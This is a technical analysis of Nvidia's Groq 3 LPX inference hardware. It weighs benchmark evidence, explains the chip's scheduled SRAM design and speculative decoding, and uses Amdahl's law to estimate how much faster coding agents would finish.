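The lack of multiple turns is a bigger gap, because the test did not show how LPX handles the KV cache between turns. Agents also generate in short bursts, with a median output of about 150 tokens in the recorded coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' hardware benchmark *AA-AgentPerf*. LPX would generate that many in 0.04 seconds at its August speed, so the wait for the first token, for which no figure was published, would matter far more than generation speed.

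The test therefore supports the claim that LPX can greatly shorten the decoding within each step. Nobody seems to have published a test of the claim "coding in minutes versus hours". That would require running the same agent on the same set of bugs on LPX and on an ordinary endpoint, and recording how many it fixed and how long each took.

### Nvidia's own coding test

Nvidia ran one test with coding questions, using the same model and an open-source benchmark called SPEED-Bench. The median speed was 4,767 output tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at 5,520 or faster. That median is 39% higher than the one Artificial Analysis measured at 100,000 tokens.

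Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), all Nvidia employees, built SPEED-Bench to test speculative decoding. They built it because the benefit of drafting depends on how predictable the text is, and researchers had been testing drafters on small and inconsistent sets of prompts. SpecBench, the main earlier benchmark, had only ten coding prompts.

One part of SPEED-Bench contains 880 prompts from 18 public datasets, with 80 in each of 11 categories, such as coding, mathematics, summarization and roleplay. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers represented each candidate prompt as a vector and selected prompts that were as unlike each other as possible. Around 80% of the coding problems are hard. About a fifth of the prompts are conversations of two to five turns, and the answers average roughly 650 tokens.

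The other part measures speed under load. It has 1,536 prompts at each of five fixed lengths, from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, sorted by how predictable the answers are. In both parts, the software records how many drafted tokens the main model accepts, the speed for each user, total throughput and the wait for the first token. None of these measures shows whether the generated code works, and the paper describes no use of tools.

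Nvidia did not say which part it used, how long the prompts were or how many requests it sent at once. Its reference to "coding questions" and their solutions suggests that it used the 80 coding prompts. If so, the fastest fifth was 16 prompts. Even if Nvidia used the other part, the longest prompts there are less than a third as long as those Artificial Analysis tested.

Coding probably ran faster than the Artificial Analysis prompts because code is easier to predict. With speculative decoding, the speed for one user is roughly

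tokens accepted per pass / time per pass

where a pass includes both drafting and checking. Abramovich and colleagues measured the top line of this fraction for five large models on GPUs, with drafts of three tokens, so that a pass could yield four at most. With the model Qwen3-Next and its built-in drafter, a pass yielded 3.34 tokens on coding, 2.66 on summarization and 2.09 on roleplay. Summarization is perhaps the category closest to Artificial Analysis' long-text prompts. Across all the trained drafters in the study, coding yielded between 0% and 45% more tokens per pass than summarization did, and LPX's 39% falls within that range.

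The spread within Nvidia's results also suggests that LPX was using a drafter. Nvidia's compiler schedules every operation in advance, so a pass should take nearly the same time whatever the text. Yet the 80th percentile was 16% above the median, which would make sense if the model accepted more guesses on some tasks than on others. Differences in prompt length could also have contributed, but probably not much, since speeds were similar at 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

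Part of the gap between the two medians may come from how the testers counted tokens. Nvidia specifies the tokenizer for the Artificial Analysis results but not for its coding test. If Nvidia counted Gemma's own tokens in the coding test, the two medians are in slightly different units.

A system that is fast on short coding questions may be slower late in an agent's session. Abramovich and colleagues found that drafters trained on short texts became much less accurate when prompts exceeded their training length, although a standard adjustment recovered much of the lost accuracy. LPX did not slow down at 100,000 tokens in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, which is reassuring, but neither test combined code with a very long context, as a coding agent's work does.

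The paper also criticises research on speculative decoding for often reporting gains for one request at a time, whereas commercial services handle many. The gains usually shrink as the batch grows, and in some of the paper's tests on GPUs, drafting made generation slower. If much of LPX's speed comes from a drafter, it could lose some of that advantage when handling many requests at once.

Nvidia's coding result is more relevant to programmers than the Artificial Analysis result, but it is weaker evidence because Nvidia ran the test itself and did not report the test conditions. The benchmark's prompts are public, so others can repeat the test once they have access to an LPX endpoint.

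### The stage demonstration

The highest speed Nvidia has shown for LPX is a self-reported 10,996 tokens per second in its Hot Chips demonstration, 2.3 times Nvidia's own coding median. Neither Tom's Hardware nor ServeTheHome gives the prompt, the prompt and answer lengths, or the number of requests.

Without the number of requests, it isn't certain that the figure is a speed for one user. ServeTheHome writes that a rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second, which could also describe the combined output for several users. Tom's Hardware presents the figure as a higher number of the same kind as the single-user result, which is the more natural reading for a demonstration about responsiveness.

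If the figure was for one user, very predictable text could account for much of the extra speed, and a short prompt might have helped a little. Nvidia has not explained the extra speed, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a coding agent would run.

### AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis has a separate benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that comes much closer to agentic coding. It launched on 12 June 2026, ten weeks before the LPX announcement. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once while keeping each at a set speed.

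The agents replay recorded sessions. Artificial Analysis made the recordings by having three open models fix issues in public code repositories through an agent program called OpenCode, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The sessions run for up to 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average roughly 27,000. That average is far below the median of 119,000 that Zhu and colleagues logged in developers' daily work, so AgentPerf probably understates how much long contexts strain a system.

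Each simulated agent sends the model requests from one session after another. No tools run. Instead, the agent pauses after each tool call for a time based on real tool durations (median about one second), so every system faces comparable delays. Vendors may use speculative decoding, cache reuse and separate chips for prefill, as they would in a commercial service, and Artificial Analysis checks that these methods do not make the output less accurate. It gives vendors 500 sample sessions for tuning and keeps the full test set private.

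The first results were for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis set three levels of service.

| Level | Output speed per agent | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | up to 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | up to 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | up to 3 seconds |

To pass, a system had to meet the target speed on three-quarters of requests and the target wait on 95% of them. Artificial Analysis doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed the range to find the largest number the system could sustain. It calculated "agents per megawatt" by dividing that number by the power the chips drew, excluding processors, networking and cooling.

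Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 far outperformed the older H200. In its technical post on the launch, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, or 57.5 and 1.4 agents per GPU. It gives these figures for a level of 30 tokens per second and lists the three levels as 30, 100 and 300. Artificial Analysis' own levels are more reliable because it ran the benchmark, and Nvidia used 20 and 60 in its other launch post. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, though Nvidia claims a gain of up to 20 times in both posts. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 configuration and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

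By November, Artificial Analysis no longer used the number of agents as its headline result. It now tests each system at fixed levels of concurrency and plots total throughput against speed per request. This format suits systems like LPX better because it shows how fast a system is even if it serves few agents.

LPX does not appear to have an AgentPerf result. The first round covered only Nvidia and AMD GPUs, although Artificial Analysis invited entries from designs that use only SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that LPX relies on. Nvidia has since submitted Vera Rubin NVL72. One of its setups in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* uses eight Rubin GPUs to serve a single request at a time, with software specialised for low latency. Nvidia sells LPX for the same purpose, but this setup uses only GPUs.

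### MLPerf Endpoints and AgentX

The MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 benchmark also uses agents' work. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs it and on 9 November 2026 published the results that Nvidia cites. According to Nvidia (2026), the benchmark sends coding and business workflows to a system through its endpoint. In sessions with more than ten model responses, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. This is much closer to the daily work that Zhu and colleagues logged.

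The business sessions start with a very large shared prompt of tool definitions and company rules, and often finish in a few turns, according to Workato, a software company that worked on the benchmark with MLCommons, AMD, Intel and Nvidia. A system does well on them by reusing the same cached text across thousands of conversations. The coding sessions place more demand on the memory that holds each agent's growing context.

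MLPerf Endpoints also checks quality more directly than the August test did. During the speed test, it compares the model's tool calls with reference values. A separate run uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to check that the model can still solve whole tasks. Neither check measures how quickly an agent fixes a bug, but a vendor that served a degraded model to gain speed would risk a lower score.

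Nvidia's main example was Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 32 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia served 1,024 requests at once, producing 41,414 tokens per second in total and 50.4 per user. On 48 GB300 GPUs, it served 48 requests, producing 2,210 tokens per second in total and 56.2 per user. Dividing each total by the system's operating power gives about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Vera Rubin and 37 for GB300, an 11-fold gain. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result is still provisional.

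No submission appears to have included LPX. Nvidia's descriptions of its results mention only GPU systems, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) credits the results to Vera Rubin NVL72 without mentioning LPX. Nvidia lists its technical post on the benchmark on its *Groq 3 LPX* topic page, but that may only reflect how it tags posts about the wider Vera Rubin platform.

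SemiAnalysis launched a third agentic benchmark, AgentX, on 24 August, the day Nvidia announced the LPX result. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* says the benchmark reproduces the pattern of real Claude Code sessions that users agreed to share, including request length, the amount of reused text and timing, but not the prompts or code. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) lists GPUs from Nvidia and AMD at launch. Nvidia later reported that Vera Rubin NVL72 had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 NVL72 at 160 tokens per second per user, but that comparison did not involve LPX either.

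### Why LPX may be missing

All three benchmarks emphasize how much work a system does for the power it uses, which is not LPX's strength. ServeTheHome reports from Nvidia's Hot Chips talk that adding LPUs raises per-user speed by up to five times at the fast end, but total throughput efficiency falls as the LPUs take over more of the work. At 50 tokens per second, the speed in Nvidia's MLPerf example, LPX would offer little benefit.

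AgentPerf originally had a more suitable category. In June, Artificial Analysis planned to test gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 2,000 tokens per second with a first token within one second. The current methodology lists six models, but not gpt-oss-120b. LPX would have to share the work with GPUs on models of a trillion parameters or more, because an LPX rack has only 128 GB of memory.

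LPX is also new, and Nvidia may not have had time to prepare an entry. AgentPerf accepts new results on a rolling basis, and so does MLPerf Endpoints (MLCommons, 2026), so Nvidia need not wait for another annual round. A high-speed result with LPX and Vera Rubin working together would be much better evidence for the coding claim than anything published so far.

The table lists the tests discussed here, with LPX speeds in output tokens per second.

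| Test | Who ran it | Workload | Concurrency | LPX result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed test, August 2026 | Artificial Analysis, on Nvidia's machine | Single prompts of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens | 1 | Medians of 3,382 and 3,431 |
| SPEED-Bench | Nvidia | Coding questions | Not published | Median 4,767, 80th percentile 5,520 |
| Hot Chips demonstration | Nvidia | Not published | Not published | 10,996 |
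| AA-AgentPerf | Artificial Analysis | Replayed coding-agent sessions | Many levels | None found |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | Vendors, with verification by MLCommons | Coding and business agent sessions | 48 and 1,024 in Nvidia's Kimi K3 example | None found |
| AgentX | SemiAnalysis | Request patterns from Claude Code sessions | Varies | None found |

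## How does Groq 3 LPX generate more than 3,000 tokens per second?

When a GPU decodes for a single user, reading the model's weights on every pass takes most of the time. The weights of Gemma 4 31B fill about 31 GB at 8 bits each. Nvidia gives a total memory bandwidth of 1.6 PB (1,600 TB) per second for its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, or about 22 TB per second for each GPU. One pass on one GPU therefore takes at least

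31 GB / 22 TB per second ≈ 1.4 milliseconds

which allows about 710 passes per second.

Real GPUs get fairly close to limits of this kind. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, ran the same model at 16 bits on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, with three requests of 32,000 tokens each. In one exploratory run, a decode step took 50.7 milliseconds and required reading about 73 GB, roughly 85% of it weights. The GPU therefore read about 1.4 TB per second, or about 70% of its rated bandwidth.

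An LPX rack can read 40 PB per second, so reading 31 GB takes about 0.8 microseconds, or 1.6 if the weights are at 16 bits. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second, or about 291 microseconds per token, so memory bandwidth does not limit LPX's speed.

Groq 3 LPX's lead over GPUs also depends on more than total bandwidth. If all 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack read their share of the weights at once, they would finish in 19 microseconds, which would allow more than 50,000 passes per second. GPU services run much slower than that. To read the weights together, the GPUs have to divide up every layer and then combine their results, and combining can easily take longer than reading.

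### Small, fast memory

The LP30 chip in LPX keeps the weights in SRAM, on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, while a Rubin GPU keeps them in HBM, in separate memory chips beside the processor. SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than HBM, so a chip has room for little of it. The specifications in the table come from Nvidia's product page and its posts on the platform, except for the GPU memory size, which comes from Tom's Hardware.

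| | One LP30 | LPX rack (256 LP30s) | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fast memory | 500 MB SRAM | 128 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 40 PB/s | about 22 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it | 3.3 microseconds | 3.2 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Peak arithmetic, in quadrillions of operations per second | 1.2 (8-bit) | 315 (8-bit) | 50 (4-bit) |

One LP30 has about seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but less than 1/500 of its memory capacity. The LPX rack also contains 12 TB of DDR5 memory, but that is far too slow to supply the weights for every token at this speed.

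Arithmetic does not limit the speed either. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, or 61 billion in total, which the rack could do in 0.2 microseconds at its peak rate.

Nvidia has described two layouts for the rack, both with 256 LP30 chips. In March, Nvidia listed 32 trays of eight chips, as does StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026). In December, Nvidia (2026) described 16 larger trays of 16 chips, with a direct link between every pair of chips in a tray. The larger tray is probably a revision made for production, but it is unclear which layout the August machine had.

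### Splitting each layer across chips

The simplest way to spread a model over many chips is to give each chip its own layers and have it pass its results to the next chip, which StorageReview compares to an assembly line. This works well when many requests are in progress, but a single request uses only one chip at a time while the others wait. If the LP30s read their shares of the weights one after another, at 150 TB per second, it would take 207 microseconds at 8 bits per weight and 413 at 16 bits, which is already more than the 291 microseconds available for each token.

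To use the bandwidth of several chips at once, engineers split each layer across them, a technique called tensor parallelism. Between layers, Gemma 4 31B represents each token as a list of 5,376 numbers. The feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately, expands this list to 21,504 numbers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. If 16 chips share this work, each stores a sixteenth of the weights and computes 1,344 of the 21,504 numbers.

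The chips then have to combine their results before the model can continue. They usually do this twice per layer, once after attention (which relates a token to earlier ones) and once after the feed-forward part. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, so a pass needs about 120 exchanges, and each has to finish before the next can start.

Nvidia divides the time for each transfer into two parts:

time per transfer = first-bit latency + data / bandwidth

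First-bit latency is the time the system spends choosing a link, synchronizing the sender with the receiver and resolving conflicts when two chips need the same link. It stays the same however little data is sent. The 5,376 numbers for one token take up only about 11 KB at 16 bits each, which an LP30 could send in about 8 nanoseconds if it used all its links.

If the fixed delay were 5 microseconds per exchange, the 120 exchanges would take 600 microseconds, limiting the system to about 1,700 passes per second regardless of memory bandwidth. Adding chips shortens the time spent on reading and arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce this delay and may lengthen it. The delay matters less when a system serves many users together, because each exchange carries more data and the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of the total time.

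### Scheduling every transfer in advance

LPX reduces the fixed delay by settling these questions before the model runs. Nvidia's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, schedules what every processing unit and link does on each clock cycle.

This plan works only if the chips' timing never varies. Most processors keep recently used data in caches, guess which way a program will branch, and reorder instructions while they wait for data. These methods save time on average, but they make it hard to predict how long any single operation will take. Tom's Hardware reports that the LPU uses none of them.

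The compiler places all data at known addresses in SRAM. Data moves through the chip at exactly one step per clock cycle, so the compiler can calculate arrival times by addition. If two units are ten steps apart, the data arrives ten cycles after it leaves. This regularity is especially useful when many chips share a layer, because one late chip would delay all the others.

ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference at NVIDIA* points out that scheduling instructions in advance is common in VLIW (very long instruction word) processors, an older family of designs. This scheduling suits a dense language model well because the model runs the same layers in the same order for every token.

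The schedule also covers the network. Each LP30 has 96 links running at 112 gigabits per second. They connect pairs of chips directly, and a chip can relay data meant for another. Because the compiler has chosen every route and departure time in advance, the data needs no address labels, and the chips need no hardware to control the traffic. The receiving chip uses the data on the cycle it arrives.

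Each chip has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. The links use a protocol that cancels the drift, and the software periodically resynchronizes the chips.

Tom's Hardware gives the resulting chip-to-chip latency as 350 nanoseconds, or 525 cycles at the 1.5 GHz clock speed Nvidia published in December. If each exchange took one hop, 120 exchanges would take 42 microseconds, compared with 600 microseconds in the illustration above.

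LPX can overlap part of the remaining delay with computation. The compiler divides both computation and communication into pieces of 320 bytes, or 320 numbers at 8 bits. A chip can send each piece as soon as it is ready, before the whole matrix multiplication finishes. In the 16-chip example, each chip's 1,344 numbers make just over four pieces, so the chip can send the first while it computes the rest.

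The schedule can't cover GPUs and external memory, which respond at less predictable times. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia connects them to the LPUs through an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip.

### The design's origin in "Think Fast"

Groq published the basis of this design in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Its paper *Think Fast*, presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA, described a chip called the Tensor Streaming Processor. Tom's Hardware traces the LP30 directly to that design and notes that Nvidia's speakers reused the paper's title at Hot Chips. The paper's subtitle refers to deep learning in general, so the design was not made specifically for language models. A later paper, *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*, extended the approach from one chip to many.

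The network has grown since Groq's first chip but works on the same principle, according to StorageReview. That chip had 330 GB per second of bandwidth to other chips, and the LP30 has about 2.5 TB per second. An earlier Groq system spread 264 chips over four racks, while LPX fits 256 into one. LPX keeps the older machines' software-scheduled links and small groups of fully connected chips.

### Five microseconds per layer

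If each pass through the model's 60 layers produces one token, a speed of 3,431 tokens per second allows 291 microseconds per pass, or about 4.9 microseconds (7,300 clock cycles) per layer. Nvidia has not published how many chips share each layer. The table assumes 8-bit weights and 16 chips per layer, the number in one of the newer trays.

| Part of a layer's work | Time in microseconds | Share of the budget |
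|---|---|---|
| Reading 0.52 GB of weights | 0.2 | 4% |
| Two exchanges of one hop each | 0.7 | 14% |
| Everything else | 3.9 | 81% |

The published specifications account for little of the time. Some of the remainder is probably spent on further communication, since combining results from many chips can take several hops. The rest may come from the sequence of small operations inside each layer. The model has to normalize the numbers, compute the attention, normalize again and run two stages of feed-forward multiplication, and most of these steps need the complete result of the one before. After the last layer, it also has to score about 262,000 possible next tokens and choose one.

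Delays from communication and waiting seem to limit LPX's speed, because reading and arithmetic take too little time to be the bottleneck. Nvidia's emphasis on first-bit latency also suggests this, but confirming it would require a full breakdown of how the time is spent.

### Why a longer prompt did not slow it down

LPX ran at nearly the same speed with 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, although the longer prompt gives it a larger KV cache to read. Nvidia attributes this to the LPU's deterministic design and a high degree of tensor parallelism, but Gemma 4's attention design contributes at least as much.

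The model's 50 local layers look back only 1,024 tokens, so they stop adding to the cache early in the prompt. After that, only the 10 global layers add to it. Bainsla gives the model's dimensions, which are enough to calculate the cache's exact size at 16 bits.

| Cache | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 local layers | 0.84 GB | 0.84 GB |
| 10 global layers | 0.82 GB | 8.19 GB |
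| Total | 1.66 GB | 9.03 GB |

If the local layers also cached every token, the cache would be about 90 GB at 100,000 tokens. The cache and the 16-bit weights together would not fit in the rack's 128 GB of SRAM.

The real cache could be smaller than the table suggests. Google designed the global layers so that a system can store much of the key and value data only once, which saves up to 37.5% of those layers' cache. The open serving engines that Bainsla examined did not use this saving, and Nvidia has not said whether its own software does. With that saving and 8-bit storage, the total cache at 100,000 tokens would be about 3 GB.

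Even without it, the longer prompt adds only 7.4 GB of data to read in each pass. This takes about 3 microseconds, or 1% of the time per token, with 16 chips reading at a time, as in the budget above. The longer prompt also requires more arithmetic for attention. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes about as many operations as all the model's weights do, which adds about 3 more microseconds on 16 chips running at their peak rate.

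The fixed delays hardly change. The model still has 60 layers, so the number of exchanges per pass stays about the same. Nvidia divides both the weights and the cache among chips. Each chip can process its own stretch of the earlier tokens and pass on a small partial result, which is the same size however long the stretch is.

On a GPU limited by memory bandwidth, with weights and cache at 16 bits, increasing the context from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would add only about 12% to the data read per pass. The test was therefore fairly easy for any hardware. LPX passed it, but testing a model with a larger cache would show much more clearly how well the design handles long contexts.

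### How speculative decoding adds speed

The calculations so far assume one token per pass, but speculative decoding can produce several. vLLM (2026), an open-source software project for serving models, describes the procedure. A drafter proposes a few tokens, and the main model evaluates all of them in one pass. The system then accepts the proposed tokens in order until it reaches one that the main model rejects. It replaces that token with the main model's own and discards the rest.

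Suppose a program so far ends in "return sum(" and the drafter proposes three tokens: "values", ")" and "*". The main model accepts the first two but replaces "*" with "/", so one pass produces three tokens. If the model had accepted all three proposals, it would also have added a fourth token, and if it had rejected the first, the pass would still have produced one.

The average depends on how often the main model accepts a proposal. Abramovich and colleagues give the general formula. For a draft of three tokens, if the model accepts each with the same probability a whenever it has accepted those before it, the average number of tokens per pass is

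1 + a + a² + a³

With a at 80%, this comes to 2.95 tokens, and with a at 50%, to 1.88.

Drafting takes time too, but Google DeepMind gave Gemma's drafter only four layers, compared with 60 in the main model. The drafter reuses the main model's KV cache, so it does not have to process the prompt separately. If a drafter layer takes about as long as a main-model layer, drafting three tokens adds 12 layers' worth of time, or a fifth of the time for one pass through the main model.

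If an ordinary pass took 600 microseconds, the machine would generate 1,667 tokens per second. If each round with drafting took 720 microseconds, the speed would rise to about 4,100 tokens per second at 80% acceptance and about 2,600 at 50%. The same model on the same machine would therefore run more than 50% faster on the more predictable text.

With a standard method called rejection sampling, speculative decoding produces text with exactly the same probabilities as the main model alone would. It is therefore compatible with Nvidia's statement that its configuration lost no quality.

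The technique helps on a GPU mainly because the GPU reads the weights once for several tokens. LPX reads its weights so quickly that this saves little time. It should still benefit, because several tokens also share the fixed delay of each exchange. The intermediate results for four tokens come to about 43 KB, which an LP30 could send over all its links in 32 nanoseconds, still far less than the 350 nanoseconds of latency.

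### Did the August system use it?

LPX probably used speculative decoding to reach its Gemma 4 results, but Nvidia has not said so. In its technical post, Nvidia describes the technique only as one way to combine LPX with GPUs, where a small draft model runs on LPX and the large model runs on the GPUs.

Speed varied with the text, even though LPX follows a fixed schedule. The most likely explanation is that the number of tokens per pass varied, which suggests speculative decoding, since without it each pass always produces one token.

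The gap between the median speeds on long prompts and on coding questions is also about the right size. If Gemma's drafter did as well on LPX as Qwen3-Next's did on summarization and coding in the tests by Abramovich and colleagues, the two speeds would imply these times per pass:

2.66 tokens / 3,431 tokens per second ≈ 775 microseconds

3.34 tokens / 4,767 tokens per second ≈ 701 microseconds

These are within about 10% of each other, as expected if the time per pass is nearly constant. This is only a rough check, because the acceptance figures come from a different model and drafter.

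If the inference is right, each layer had about 12 or 13 microseconds instead of 4.9, including the time for drafting. LPX would then make about 1,300 to 1,400 passes per second, roughly twice the limit for a single Rubin GPU with 8-bit weights, and the rest of the speed would come from the drafter. At that rate, the 10,996 tokens per second in Nvidia's Hot Chips demonstration would require about eight tokens per pass. A longer draft and very predictable text could achieve that, but Nvidia may also have used a faster configuration on stage.

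## How much sooner would a coding agent finish its work?

Nvidia's claim of "coding in minutes versus hours" holds for tasks where the model writes a lot and its tools finish quickly. LPX would shorten the average request in developers' logs by only about a quarter.

Nvidia illustrates the gain with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and output. LPX would decode them in about 1.5 seconds at its August speed, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Nvidia adds that popular agentic tools run closer to 60 tokens per second, a speed at which the same text takes 83 seconds. That baseline is fair, since Zhu and colleagues logged a median of 61.3 for Codex, and Sarah Chieng's talk *Fast Models Need Slow Developers* (AI Engineer, 2026) gives roughly 40 to 60 for Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models.

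### A session of 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. In each one the model generates 5,000 tokens and then waits 5 seconds for a tool, such as a short test run. At v tokens per second, this illustrative session takes

100 × (5,000 / v + 5) seconds

if prefill is left out.

| Output speed (tokens per second) | Generation | Tools | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (popular coding tools) | 2 h 19 min | 8 min | 2 h 27 min |
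| 870 (nearest rival in August) | 10 min | 8 min | 18 min |
| 3,431 (LPX) | 2 min | 8 min | 11 min |

LPX cuts the session from hours to minutes compared with the ordinary service, generating tokens 57 times as fast and finishing about 14 times as fast. It generates tokens four times as fast as its nearest rival but finishes only 1.7 times as fast, because tools take up the same 8 minutes in both sessions. Adding the 3.1 seconds that Codex users waited for the first token of each step would bring the session to 16 minutes on LPX and 23 on the rival, making LPX 1.4 times as fast.

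Nvidia's assumption of 5,000 tokens per step also favours LPX. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a step produced about 520 tokens on average, and an entire request about 4,800, so Nvidia's figure is closer to the output of a whole request than of a single step.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a task spends a share p of its time on one part, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

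overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

On the ordinary service, generation takes 94% of the illustrative session, so p is 0.94 and making generation 57 times as fast makes the whole session 14 times as fast. On the rival's machine, generation takes only 53% of the session. The overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s is. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies this rule to AI-written chip designs. If generation took 20% of a project's time, a generator 20 times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of 1.235, and an instant generator would speed it up by a factor of 1.25.

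In the next table, the session still has 100 steps of 5,000 tokens, but the tool time varies.

| Tool time per step | At 60 tokens/s | At 870 | At 3,431 | LPX's gain over 60 | LPX's gain over 870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 19 min | 10 min | 2 min | 57 | 3.9 |
| 1 second | 2 h 21 min | 11 min | 4 min | 34 | 2.7 |
| 5 seconds | 2 h 27 min | 18 min | 11 min | 14 | 1.7 |
| 17 seconds | 2 h 47 min | 38 min | 31 min | 5.4 | 1.2 |
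| 1 minute | 3 h 59 min | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 42 min | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The 17-second row is close to the average tool time per step that Zhu and colleagues recorded. With a minute of tool time per step, LPX barely improves on its rival, and the session takes hours on any machine. Some agents wait even longer for their tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of ten agent applications, including one that does machine-learning research. That agent's experiments took 90% of its running time, so instant generation would make it at most 1.1 times as fast.

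### How agents divide their time

Studies disagree widely about how much of a coding agent's time goes to generation. The largest, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June. Several smaller studies ran agents on test tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers 144 tasks and includes the time taken to start each agent and its container. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) includes coding among seven benchmarks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compares several agent programs, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives agents a fixed amount of time.

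The last column applies Amdahl's law to show the most that an instant model, with no wait for the first token, could achieve.

| Study | Model's share of time | Tools' share | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 85% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, software and terminal tasks | at least 82% | up to 18% | at least 5.6 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | up to 61% | 39% | 2.6 |
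| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | up to 87% | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 60% | 1.7 |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up | 1.7–1.8 |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 27–46% | 54–73% | 1.4–1.9 |

The two studies of everyday use report different shares of time for tools, probably because they calculated them differently. Liu and colleagues found that the median tool call took 0.17 seconds but the average took 16.7, because a few builds and commands ran for minutes. Model calls were about as numerous as tool calls and took a median of 5.3 seconds. Tools would therefore almost certainly account for far more than 5% of the total hours, so Liu and colleagues' shares probably describe a typical session. Zhu and colleagues did add up the hours, and found that 4% of tool calls accounted for 85% of the tool time. Their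 median request still had 28.8 seconds of generation and only 0.3 seconds of tool use.

The time saved also depends on the speed of the original service. Yuan and colleagues used two older GPUs, whose slow generation raised the model's share of the running time. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), a study of other kinds of agent, moving one agent to a system with a better GPU cut the model's share from about 88% to 77%. Each further gain in generation speed therefore saves less time than the one before.

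### What LPX would do for an average request

To separate decoding from the wait for the first token, the law needs more than two parts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form, in which each part has its own share w and its own speedup s:

overall speedup = 1 / (w₁ / s₁ + w₂ / s₂ + …)

In the Codex logs, decoding made up about two-thirds of the time spent on the model. If the same split applied to Claude Code, the average request would consist of 28% decoding, 13% waiting for first tokens and 59% tool use. LPX would speed up the decoding by a factor of 56, which gives

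1 / (0.28 / 56 + 0.13 + 0.59) ≈ 1.4

The average request would take 3.1 minutes instead of 4.3. A service running at 870 tokens per second would need about four seconds more than LPX.

This estimate somewhat understates the benefit of fast generation, because the tool time includes more than running code. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, about 239 hours went to ExitPlanMode, which Claude Code uses to ask a user to approve a plan. Another 80 hours went to sub-agents, which are models generating text. Leaving out the approvals and counting the sub-agents as generation would raise the maximum speedup from 1.7 to about 1.9.

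A typical request would speed up more than the average one, because it contains almost no tool time. If decoding were nearly instant, the model's 29 seconds of work might shrink to about 10. A developer would notice the difference many times a day, though it would save only seconds each time.

Only one in a hundred requests in these logs took longer than 44 minutes. Nvidia's claim fits large assignments better. *AgentTime* (2026) timed agents as they re-implemented whole programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 177. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so the choice of model and agent program can matter as much as a large gain in hardware speed. If tools took a fifth of the 85 minutes and decoding took the rest, LPX's speedup would cut the run to about 18 minutes. If tools took three-fifths, the run would still take about 52 minutes. Both figures assume that LPX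 could run a model like Opus as fast as it runs Gemma.

### Many attempts by a weaker model

A faster agent is only useful if it can do the job, and Gemma 4 31B is far behind the leading coding models. It scored zero on both of Artificial Analysis' newer coding tests. On a different benchmark, which involved re-implementing whole programs, Opus 4.8, by then an older model, passed 65.1% of the tests on average. The scores are not directly comparable, but re-implementing whole programs is much more demanding than anything Gemma has been shown to do.

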